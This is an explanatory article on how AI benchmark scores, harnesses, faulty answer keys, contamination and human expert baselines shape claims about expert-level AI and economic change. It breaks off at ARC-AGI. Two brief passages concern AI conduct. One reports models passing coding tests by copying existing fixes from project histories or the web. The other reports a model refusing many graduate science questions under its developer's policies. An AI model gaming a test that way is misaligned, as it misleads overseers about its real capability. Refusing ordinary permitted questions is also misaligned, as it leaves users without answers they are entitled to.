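# From benchmark scores to human expert levels and economic transformation

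## What a capability threshold claim says, step by step

People who follow artificial intelligence mostly measure its progress by tests. A developer releases a new model and publishes its percentage score on a set of questions or assignments alongside people's score. If the model scored higher, some people will soon describe it as working "at expert level", and others will draw conclusions about employment or economic growth. These are claims about a capability threshold, a stated level of performance that supposedly marks a change in what AI can do or cause.

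The test is normally a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The model always runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and limits its time or cost, and the same model can score quite differently in different harnesses. To interpret the percentage, researchers look for a human baseline, which is the score that a described group of people got on the same benchmark or an estimate of what they would get. The group is often domain experts, people with professional or doctoral training in the field that the tasks come from. A benchmark has reached saturation when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them.

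The two most discussed thresholds are artificial general intelligence (AGI) and transformative AI. AGI here means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, although definitions differ. Transformative AI is defined by its effect once people use it, which must change the economy on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. Commentators apply "AGI" loosely. The business professor Ethan Mollick called OpenAI's o3 model a "jagged AGI" in spring 2025, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. In November 2026 he used the same phrase for Anthropic's far stronger Fable 5.2, as the blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

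### From an exam score to the economy

Five steps lead from a test result to a statement about the economy. To see what each one adds, suppose a professional body sets an exam for tax accountants with 200 multiple-choice questions. Forty practising accountants average 140 correct answers, or 70%, and an AI model gets 160, or 80%.

| Step | What people conclude | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
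| Score the tasks | The model answers 80% of the questions correctly | The scoring rule fits the purpose |
| Compare with a human score | The model beats the accountants by ten points | The accountants tried, under comparable conditions |
| Name a level of skill | The model has expert skill in tax | The exam samples the job |
| Extend the skill to tasks and jobs | The model can do an accountant's work | The job consists of such tasks |
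| Infer economic change | Accountancy, and later the whole economy, will produce more | Firms would adopt the system, and output would grow |

The exam is evidence only for the top rows of the table, and in practice the gap between those and the bottom rows is large. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, at its launch in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real freelance projects, the best system in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from mid-2026, matched the professional's work 15.8% of the time.

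Those two results concern different models, but a similar gap appears within one model. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading systems some of the regular tasks of staff at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They marked the output by the standard they apply to colleagues. GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but the researchers say Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of its work if a person had submitted it. Low scores of this kind can rise quickly, though. The best result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025.

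### What each step assumes

Even the plain percentage depends on how the answers are marked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI ran Anthropic's Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions, and that the model refused many of them because of Anthropic's protective policies. When another Anthropic model answered the refused questions, the score was 93.18%. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell below 60%. Both figures are correct, but the higher one measures the two models working together, as a customer who switched on the fallback would use them, while the lower one measures Fable 5 alone.

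Comparing the model's 80% with the accountants' 70% depends on how hard the accountants tried. Suppose that thirty of the forty worked carefully and averaged 85%, while the other ten only wanted the participation fee and guessed, averaging 25% on questions with four options each. The average for all forty is then 70%. The model scored above the group average but below the average of the accountants who tried.

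A real case comes close to the invented one. In November 2025 Anthropic said that its model Opus 4.5 had outscored every human candidate on the two-hour test it gives applicants for performance engineering jobs, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*. Applicants for a well-paid job have good reason to try, so the human scores are a more reliable baseline than most. The conditions were less equal, because Anthropic got the top score by having the model pursue several solutions in parallel and pick the best one. Without that set-up, Opus 4.5 tied with the strongest candidate.

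Calling the model an "expert engineer" based on that result also assumes that the exam tests a representative sample of the job. The Decoder notes that the exam covers technical judgement under time pressure and leaves out social skills. An employer can accept this gap when testing people, because a person who does well on such an exam can usually also follow a conversation, remember last week's decision and ask when an instruction makes no sense. The employer cannot assume the same of a model, so somebody has to check those abilities separately.

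Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. It is hard to establish, even for benchmarks that imitate paid work. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied two standard checks to benchmarks of this kind. The structural check found that scores on them did not vary together beyond what general test-taking ability could explain. The predictive check found that a set of several factors forecast held-out economic scores modestly better than a single general index did. A sceptic can cite the first result against the claim that these benchmarks measure a distinct economic ability, and a proponent can cite the second in its favour. The paper sensibly recommends that anyone who claims validity for a benchmark name the check behind the claim.

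Suppose the exam does sample an accountant's tasks fairly, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A job usually involves a series of tasks. If a tax return takes ten steps, each dependent on the one before, and errors are independent and never corrected, the model completes the return correctly with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 95% accuracy per step the figure is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. This calculation is simplified, since real systems sometimes catch their own mistakes, but tests of longer work do show that models are less reliable on whole tasks than on the individual steps.

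*ARE-bench* (2026) gave seven models 75 requests from real research projects, each with a checklist. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, met 92.7% of checklist items on average and fully completed 66.2% of the requests. Of its 76 failed runs, 47 missed only one or two items. In *DeliverBench* (2026), which covers 11 professional projects, all seven systems scored 11 to 19 points lower on the final package than on the work leading up to it. On a financial due diligence project, Claude Opus 5 averaged 88.4 out of 100 for the separate parts and 54.6 for the package it would have given the client. Eleven projects is a small sample, but a drop in all seven systems is unlikely to be due to chance.

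Benchmarks leave out some parts of a job. The Remote Labor Index takes its 240 projects from freelancers' past work but excludes physical labour, work whose results take a long time to judge, and direct dealings with the client (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Brand and Burnham, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), reviewed this index and two other benchmarks of professional work and found the tasks well-defined and largely self-contained, with a single written instruction and no chance to ask questions. They expect high scores to go along with real usefulness, but they don't expect whole professions to be automated. They expect workers to delegate more and spend more of their time planning and checking.

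In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), researcher Anson Ho draws an example from his own work. Even if a model wrote better podcast questions than his colleagues do, they would still have to understand the answers and follow up on them during the recording. He thinks forecasters who reduce a job to one activity, then predict when AI will master it, will tend to put the date too early.

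Whether a firm adopts a model depends on how much time it saves as well as on its ability. Suppose a routine tax query takes an accountant 60 minutes, checking the model's draft takes 25, and one draft in five is so wrong that the accountant must start again. The average query then takes 25 + 0.2 × 60 = 37 minutes, a saving of 38%, which gives the firm good reason to buy the system. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 62 and the firm is better off without the system, even though the exam score is 80% in both cases. Checking time also makes the effect of the narrow failures in *ARE-bench* harder to estimate than it looks, because one missing item may take a minute to fix but an hour to find.

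Even the favourable case yields less than the headline suggests. If routine queries fill 30% of the accountants' hours, a 38% saving on them frees about 11.5% of their time. Output grows only if the accountants use that time for work that clients want to buy. So far the evidence for such gains is thin. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. In a press release by the freelance marketplace Upwork (2026), the Stanford economist Nick Bloom said that most firms in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives had reported little measurable impact. The two observations agree, though executives' impressions are an imprecise measure and Upwork has an interest in the value of human expertise.

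The reason for the lag is disputed. Hong and colleagues attribute it partly to quality. They argue that when work meets 65% of the criteria, a person still has to find and fix the rest, and that people will hand a task over once systems reach the full standard. AI as Normal Technology holds that a system could pass any agreed threshold and still change little for years, because firms must first develop products around it, train staff and reorganise, and governments must settle the rules. This took decades with electricity and computing. The two accounts differ on what happens once a system is good enough. Hong and colleagues have one such case, since Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable basic chart on most first tries and Epoch has partly automated that step. The case supports their view only weakly, because an institute that studies AI has fewer obstacles to using it than a hospital or a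 tax office.

### Who relies on these inferences

Forecasters use capability threshold claims to turn a trend in scores into a date. Ho wanted to estimate when AI would be able to rebuild one of Epoch's interactive web tools. A published trend in the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time pointed to tasks of about one day by the end of 2026. Ho guessed that a person would need several days to rebuild the tool. After making some allowance for the untidiness of the task, he estimated a 10% chance that AI could do it by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027. Epoch AI has also divided the research work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it, so that forecasters could extrapolate the share of automated tasks instead of a test score.

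Laboratories need thresholds to show the value of a new model, and they have a stake in where those thresholds are set. AI as Normal Technology points out that company leaders have promised AGI within a few years, and that part of their firms' valuation may depend on that promise. This gives them a strong incentive to declare a future system AGI. Such a declaration could still be true, but outsiders will want to see the definition and the test before giving it much weight.

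Governments want early warning, especially of the point at which AI begins to automate AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, says the existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for this. Nearly all the useful data comes from companies that choose what to release, so officials who plan for such a threshold depend on the developers they may want to regulate.

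Buyers and investors see benchmark scores in launch announcements. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, shortly before its expected stock market debut, the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compared the model's results with those of its rivals. Fable 5.2 led a coding benchmark with 69.9%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 61.2%, behind both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 53.9%, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 51.4%. A company choosing a system for its accounts department would pick differently depending on which benchmark it used, and it would still have to find out how long its staff need to check the system's work.

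## What a benchmark percentage measures and what can move it

A benchmark percentage is an average of scores on many individual problems, and the people who run the test make a series of choices before they score any of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the full procedure for one benchmark, FrontierMath. Mathematicians write and vet the problems. The model receives one problem at a time, with a prompt explaining that it may reason at length, run Python code for up to 30 seconds per call, and submit a short program that returns the answer. It may use up to a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), but once it reaches 660,000, the testing software forces it to submit. A correct answer earns one point, anything else earns zero, and the final score is the average across all problems.

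Tier 4, the hardest level, has 43 problems, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the 41 that it keeps private. The 98% that OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra therefore fits 40 solved problems out of 41, with each problem worth 2.4 percentage points. Chance can affect scores a lot on such a short test. A model with an even chance of solving each of 41 problems will average 50%, but in one run out of twenty it will score below about 35% or above about 65%. With 2,500 questions, that range narrows to between 48% and 52%.

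The number of attempts also affects the score. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once (listed in its *AI in math*). That figure pools many attempts, so it isn't comparable to the score of a single run.

Other benchmarks differ at each of these points, and their designers often don't justify their choices. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, the designers took items only from datasets that were easy to get. This can introduce biases that are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's high score on it is poor evidence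 of how the model handles large numbers. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes designers who only suggested that their test captured users' intentions better. However, the review covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that laboratories and institutes publish on their own. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

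### Wrong answer keys and unfair tests

Epoch AI reported that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems needed correction, based on second reviews of a random sample. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. That June, it released a version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, addressing errors in 42% of them. In Tier 4 alone, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. The expert reviewers had missed most of these errors, which is a reason to be cautious about low error rates based on similar reviews.

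The effect on a score is simple to work out. Suppose that a share *e* of the items has a wrong answer key, and that a model answers a share *a* of the sound items correctly but never happens to match a wrong key. Its score is then

*s* = (1 − *e*) × *a*

Even a perfect model scores at most 1 − *e*. A model must score *s* / (1 − *e*) on the sound items to reach *s* overall, so any fixed threshold is harder to reach than it looks. The table gives the required score on sound items for three thresholds.

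| Share of faulty items | To score 60% | To score 80% | To score 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 5% | 63% | 84% | 95% |
| 16.4% | 72% | 96% | Impossible |
| 30% | 86% | Impossible | Impossible |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI developers long used to advertise their models. Each task starts from a real problem reported in an open-source project. The model sees the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds only if the fixed code passes every hidden test. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 of the 138, or 59.4%. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full set.

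In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have. One test checked for a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the task description. In one case they checked for three repairs when only one was described, because the original programmer had fixed three problems at once. OpenAI audited only tasks that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% of audited tasks found faulty can't be taken as the error rate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks are sound, 16.4% of the set is faulty and the ceiling is 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading model would have been solving about 97% of the sound tasks.

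That last step assumes that no model can pass a faulty task, and the successor benchmark shows that this is unsafe. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Both counts cover only the 286 tasks an initial filter had flagged, so they leave out any faults the filter missed.

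With about 30% of tasks broken, scores should stop near 70%, but the best models had reached 80.3%. This is partly because some tests are too lenient and let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. Excluding those tasks, about 24.7% of the benchmark has faults that should make a model fail, which gives a ceiling of 75.3%. Models were therefore passing at least 5% of the tasks, or about 37, despite such faults. They could have guessed the missing requirement from the surrounding code or already known the answer.

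### Contamination and retrieval

Contamination means that a model was trained on the test items or their solutions. OpenAI suspected it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (6.2 percentage points) that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and the software version that introduced it.

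OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task description from little more than its identification number. These cases show that the models had seen some of the tasks before, but not how many points each model gained as a result, which may well differ between models.

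A model can also find the answer during the test. The index publisher Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Hyrax (2026), a secondary source, reports that the coding-tool company Cursor found that 63% of the successful fixes by Claude Opus 4.8 came from the project history or the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The higher score therefore measures search as well as programming. Looking up an existing fix is acceptable at work, but it won't help with a fault that nobody has repaired yet.

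Keeping items private lowers the risk, although someone always has access. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath questions and can see the problems and solutions for all except 50. This access is not evidence of misuse, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's word that there has been none.

### The same model in two harnesses

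Cursor changed a score by 14 points by altering only the harness. A much larger gap appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals players must discover. The score reflects how many actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both results on launch day. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

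| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations when space runs out. The best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100 with the Standard harness.

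OpenAI had already explained why memory matters so much here in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With the official harness, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Harnesses affect other companies' models too. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% but cleared every level in a harness that Nvidia built.

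OpenAI recommends testing with the settings its customers get. It obviously benefits from the higher score this produces, but that score is also more useful to customers who want to know how the product will perform. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and because it thinks a future AGI should cope under those conditions. It is a mistake to compare scores across the two setups, as many outlets, including TNW, did when they compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

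A developer that can choose among harnesses, effort levels and repeated runs can also choose the best result. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call this "benchmaxxing", and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as rerunning a test with slightly different prompts, software or computing budgets to find the highest score. This can inflate a score without any dishonesty. If random variation between runs has a standard deviation of two points, the best of five runs will on average exceed the model's true mean by about 2.3 points. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few points of noise, TNW reports. After the launch, OpenAI revised five published figures, including the FrontierMath score it gave for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI considers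 such revisions routine because the model version and the grading are still changing in the last hours before a release. He thinks companies should state what changed.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

When a benchmark saturates, its designers need harder questions, and a quick way to find them is to discard every question that current models answer correctly. To build *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 academic questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested each proposed question on leading models and rejected those the models got right. Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, says that 13,000 questions went on to expert review and that 3,000 made up the first public release.

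The starting score on such a test is low by design. For example, if a model answers 8,500 of 10,000 questions correctly, the designers keep the 1,500 it got wrong. That model scores zero on the new benchmark, or perhaps 8% if it gets some right on a second try. If a later model correctly answers 60% of those 1,500 questions and all of the others, the same progress is a rise from 8% to 60% on the benchmark and from 85% to 94% on the original pool. If the designers had screened with a weaker model, the starting score would have been just as low, but the later model would have scored higher. The rise has no natural unit, and a score of 60% doesn't mean that the model knows 60% of what an expert knows.

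Phan and colleagues took the low early scores as a sign of a significant gap between models and experts. The gap may have been real, but whatever its size, their selection rule guaranteed low scores for the models they screened with. They are more careful about high scores, which they say would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions.

The same filter collects faulty questions, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the answer key is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have checked twice. Overall, 11.1% of the labels are wrong, but the share rises to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 image classifiers got wrong. Keeping only those images would retain about a fifth of the mislabelled images and fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.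 Language exams may behave differently, and careful checking afterwards can correct for this. In ImageNet-A, where people selected clear images after the screen, Guo found about 10% wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet itself. Still, the ImageNet result is a good reason to recheck exams built this way, as *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set out to do for Humanity's Last Exam.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put saturation and contamination into one model. They write a system's score as

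*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε* / *B*

where *q* is its true quality, *ξ* is systematic bias, for instance from leaked items, *ε* is random noise and *B* is the validity of the benchmark. An item adds most to *B* when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models. It adds little if every model solves it or none does, and less the more it has leaked. As models improve, a fixed test therefore loses validity. If *B* halves, the variance due to noise quadruples. New items at the frontier need scarce experts, and a private test maker will invest too little in them because it captures only part of their value to society.

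Esposito and Zhang don't fit their theoretical model to actual scores. It explains well why a test with one unsolved problem can't separate the best systems. However, it treats the difficult items as the most valuable part of an ageing benchmark, and its formula for an item's value has no term for a wrong answer key. Guo's results suggest that many unsolved items will be faulty. If so, experts must spend part of their time checking old questions before they write new ones.

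### Rankings and large gains

Defenders of benchmarks reply that these faults mostly affect all models alike. In the formula for faulty items, a better model still scores higher whatever the value of *e*. For example, if 30% of the items are broken, a true lead of ten points shrinks to seven.

In several cases, correcting a benchmark changed the scores but left the ranking of models mostly intact. FrontierMath scores rose after the 2026 revision while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to an Epoch AI announcement relayed in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Better tests for HumanEval, an older programming benchmark, cut reported pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%, but *BigO(Bench)* (2025) notes that the order of the models barely changed and that the few reversals were between models with nearly tied scores. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation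 Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated what models would score on translated tests without translation errors. The errors had lowered the scores, but the estimated and observed rankings correlated at above 0.999. Guo found slightly more movement after correcting labels for part of another image benchmark, with models in the top ten shifting by up to two places.

The reply is weaker for faults that favour some models over others. Contamination depends on what each company trained on, and a harness may suit one model better than its rival. *BigO(Bench)* also cites a known case in which wrong labels changed rankings because larger models had learned the same systematic errors from their training data. A ranking is also specific to its benchmark. Astra jumped on ARC-AGI-3 but showed no gain on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, where TNW reports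 that it scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within those limits, a buyer can safely use a benchmark to choose between two models if both ran on the same version of the benchmark in the same harness and the gap is well above the noise. A researcher can conclude that something substantial changed between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%. Stable rankings don't help anyone who needs the score itself, whether to compare it with a human score from different conditions or to extend a trend line towards 100%. Safety rules can also depend on the score itself. If a developer promised extra safeguards once a model reached 80% on a test whose faulty items cap the score at 70%, the rule would never apply, even if the test ranked all the developer's models correctly.

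## How the human expert score is obtained

To compare a model with people, researchers need people to take the same test. They choose whom to recruit and how many, what to pay them, and how much time, practice and outside help to allow. Then they reduce everyone's answers to a single number, which is usually the only one a chart shows.

The people used to set a human expert score can vary a lot, even within one study. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a harness for visual reasoning, compares its system with four human references. On one benchmark, two computer science graduate students attempted all 170 tasks, and the reference is the less experienced student's score. On another, 106 people recruited through the online platform Prolific played a set of games, and the reference is their median score. On a third, sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree answered the questions. The fourth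 reference comes from members of the public who tried the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Human scores often come from very small groups. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collects published human scores to place people and models on one scale. For the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, it lists 40% from one computer science doctoral student and 90% from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For VPCT, a visual test, it lists 100% from three volunteers.

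How researchers combine the answers matters as much as who gives them. Suppose five people each answer 80% of the questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Their average score is 80%. If they vote on each question, the majority is right 94% of the time. If a question counts as solved when any of the five gets it right, the score is 99.97%. Researchers have used all three methods for human baselines. For example, the Policy Lab's list gives 95.6% for HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, based on a majority vote of five crowd workers. A model that gets one attempt per question should be compared with the average person.

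### Two expert scores on GPQA Diamond

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after an adjustment for errors they identified in retrospect. Guessing would give 25%, and highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they had web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

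Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The Policy Lab lists two expert scores for this subset. People who had or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field scored 81.2%, and PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited scored 69.7%. Skilled people from other fields scored 21.9%.

That last figure is below the score for guessing, which is odd for people with doctoral training. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, a question entered the Diamond set if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts answered incorrectly. This rule raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts' score. Applied literally, it would give the checking experts 100%, so the 81.2% suggests that the rule allowed exceptions or that the figure includes other answers.

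New experts don't get this advantage. If all 448 questions had been equally hard, a new group of similar experts would have scored about 65% on the Diamond set too, because the selection would only have picked out lucky answers. Since some questions are easier than others for experts, a new group should score somewhat above 65%. The 69.7% that OpenAI's experts scored fits this explanation, though they may also have differed in skill or effort.

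Papers also report the figures for the wrong questions. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, gives 65% and 34% as the human scores on the Diamond subset, but those are the scores on the full set. A reader who compares several papers can therefore find three different expert scores for the same 198 questions.

The choice between 69.7% and 81.2% changes the date when models reached "expert level". The table uses OpenAI's models. The scores for GPT-4, o4-mini and the released version of o3 come from Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, an online registry that takes the last two from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI announced the other two scores when it released o1-preview and when it first presented o3.

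| Model | Date of score | Score | Compared with 69.7% | Compared with 81.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 39% | Below | Below |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 73.3% | Above | Below |
| o3, preview | December 2024 | 87.7% | Above | Above |
| o4-mini, high effort | April 2025 | 81.3% | Above | Above by 0.1 points |
| o3 as released, high effort | April 2025 | 83.4% | Above | Above |

A model passed the lower expert score, 69.7%, in September 2024, and the o3 preview passed the higher one, 81.2%, three months later. The smaller leads in the table mean little. One question is worth about half a percentage point, and o4-mini's lead over the higher score amounts to less than one question. If the 198 questions are treated as a sample of all those that specialists might have written, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. Neither o1-preview's lead over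 69.7% nor the released o3's lead over 81.2% exceeds a margin of about that size. The o3 preview's lead over 81.2% is 6.5 points, which slightly exceeds it.

For most purposes OpenAI's lower figure is the better one, because its experts answered questions that had already been chosen, so their answers could not affect the selection. However, OpenAI had an interest in the result, since it was about to release a model that would look better against a lower expert score. An independent group could settle the matter by paying a few dozen new specialists to answer the same questions.

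### Expert scores that nobody measured

MMLU, a test with 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law, was for years the most cited benchmark for language models. Its expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, as Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) explain in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for real exams. Where the researchers had data on how people score on the real exam, they used the 95th-percentile score, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Otherwise, they made "an educated guess".

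Hendrycks and colleagues report measured MMLU scores only for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. These workers had no special training and scored 34.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The 89.8% is a demanding standard. It represents candidates near the top of each exam, so an ordinary qualified doctor would probably score below it on the medical questions. It also combines 57 such people, since nobody is in the top 5% in law, medicine, physics and history at once. The Policy Lab classifies the figure as "domain expert", although its definition of the higher "top performer" group includes the top 5% of test takers. However, the guessed parts of the figure could be too high or too low. Models that later passed 90% exceeded an estimate of what a panel of excellent exam candidates would score.

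The human score cited for Humanity's Last Exam has even less evidence behind it. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported in February 2026 that the best model had reached 48.4%, while human experts score around 90% in their own domains. But *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan et al., 2026), the paper by the exam's creators published in Nature in January 2026, reports scores only for models. The term "expert-level" in its title refers to the questions.

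Phan and colleagues did measure how often experts disagreed with the official answers. Reviewers from leading US research universities audited 300 questions, and the question writers could reply to objections. After two rounds, with corrections in between, the estimated disagreement rate was 15.4%. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, it was about 18%, and it would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question.

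These rates make an expert score of 90% hard to believe. If qualified reviewers dispute about 15% of the answers even after hearing the writer's defence, an expert who judges the answers the same way will agree with the answer key about 85% of the time at best. In exam conditions, without the writer's explanation, the score would be lower. The audit didn't test people in those conditions, so it suggests a ceiling but can't supply the missing baseline. Until someone runs the test on people, "around 90%" is an assumption, and a model that scores above it hasn't been shown to beat any actual group of experts.

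### Eight teams on FrontierMath

FrontierMath's human score comes from an actual measurement, which is described in unusual detail. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* invited mathematicians to an event in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports the results. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject specialists took part, in eight teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code but couldn't use generative AI or ask outsiders for help. The winning teams received prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400, and everyone else got $150.

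The average team solved 19% of the 23 problems, and most teams solved between 13% and 26%. Together, the eight teams solved eight problems (about 35%), counting a problem as solved if at least one team got it right. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five (22%), more than the average team but fewer than the eight teams combined.

The 35% often reported as the human score gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model one. It also shows that the problems varied widely in difficulty. If each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, 81% of the problems would have been solved by at least one of the eight teams, but only about a third were.

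The 19%, by contrast, understates human performance. No team had specialists in all four advanced fields, so teams lacked the background knowledge to solve some problems. Epoch AI concludes that fair human performance on the day was between 20% and 30%.

To estimate a human score for the whole benchmark, Epoch AI reweighted the competition results, because research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath at the time. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%, which is the basis for Epoch AI's suggested baseline of 30% to 50%. Epoch AI also checked the method on o4-mini and got 37%, nearly double the model's measured score of 19% on the full benchmark, so the adjustment may well inflate the human score too. The easier problems in the competition may have been unusually easy for their level.

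The teams also had limited time. A team of five had about an hour of working time per problem if its members split up the list. People who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch AI thinks they might have done much better with more time. o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. The competition also predates the 2026 corrections to FrontierMath, so a model's score on the current version isn't strictly comparable with the teams' results.

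### Panels for ARC-AGI

The human scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks come from people without special training. In the first two versions, a test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation promotes the tasks as easy for people and hard for AI, so its argument depends on the human scores.

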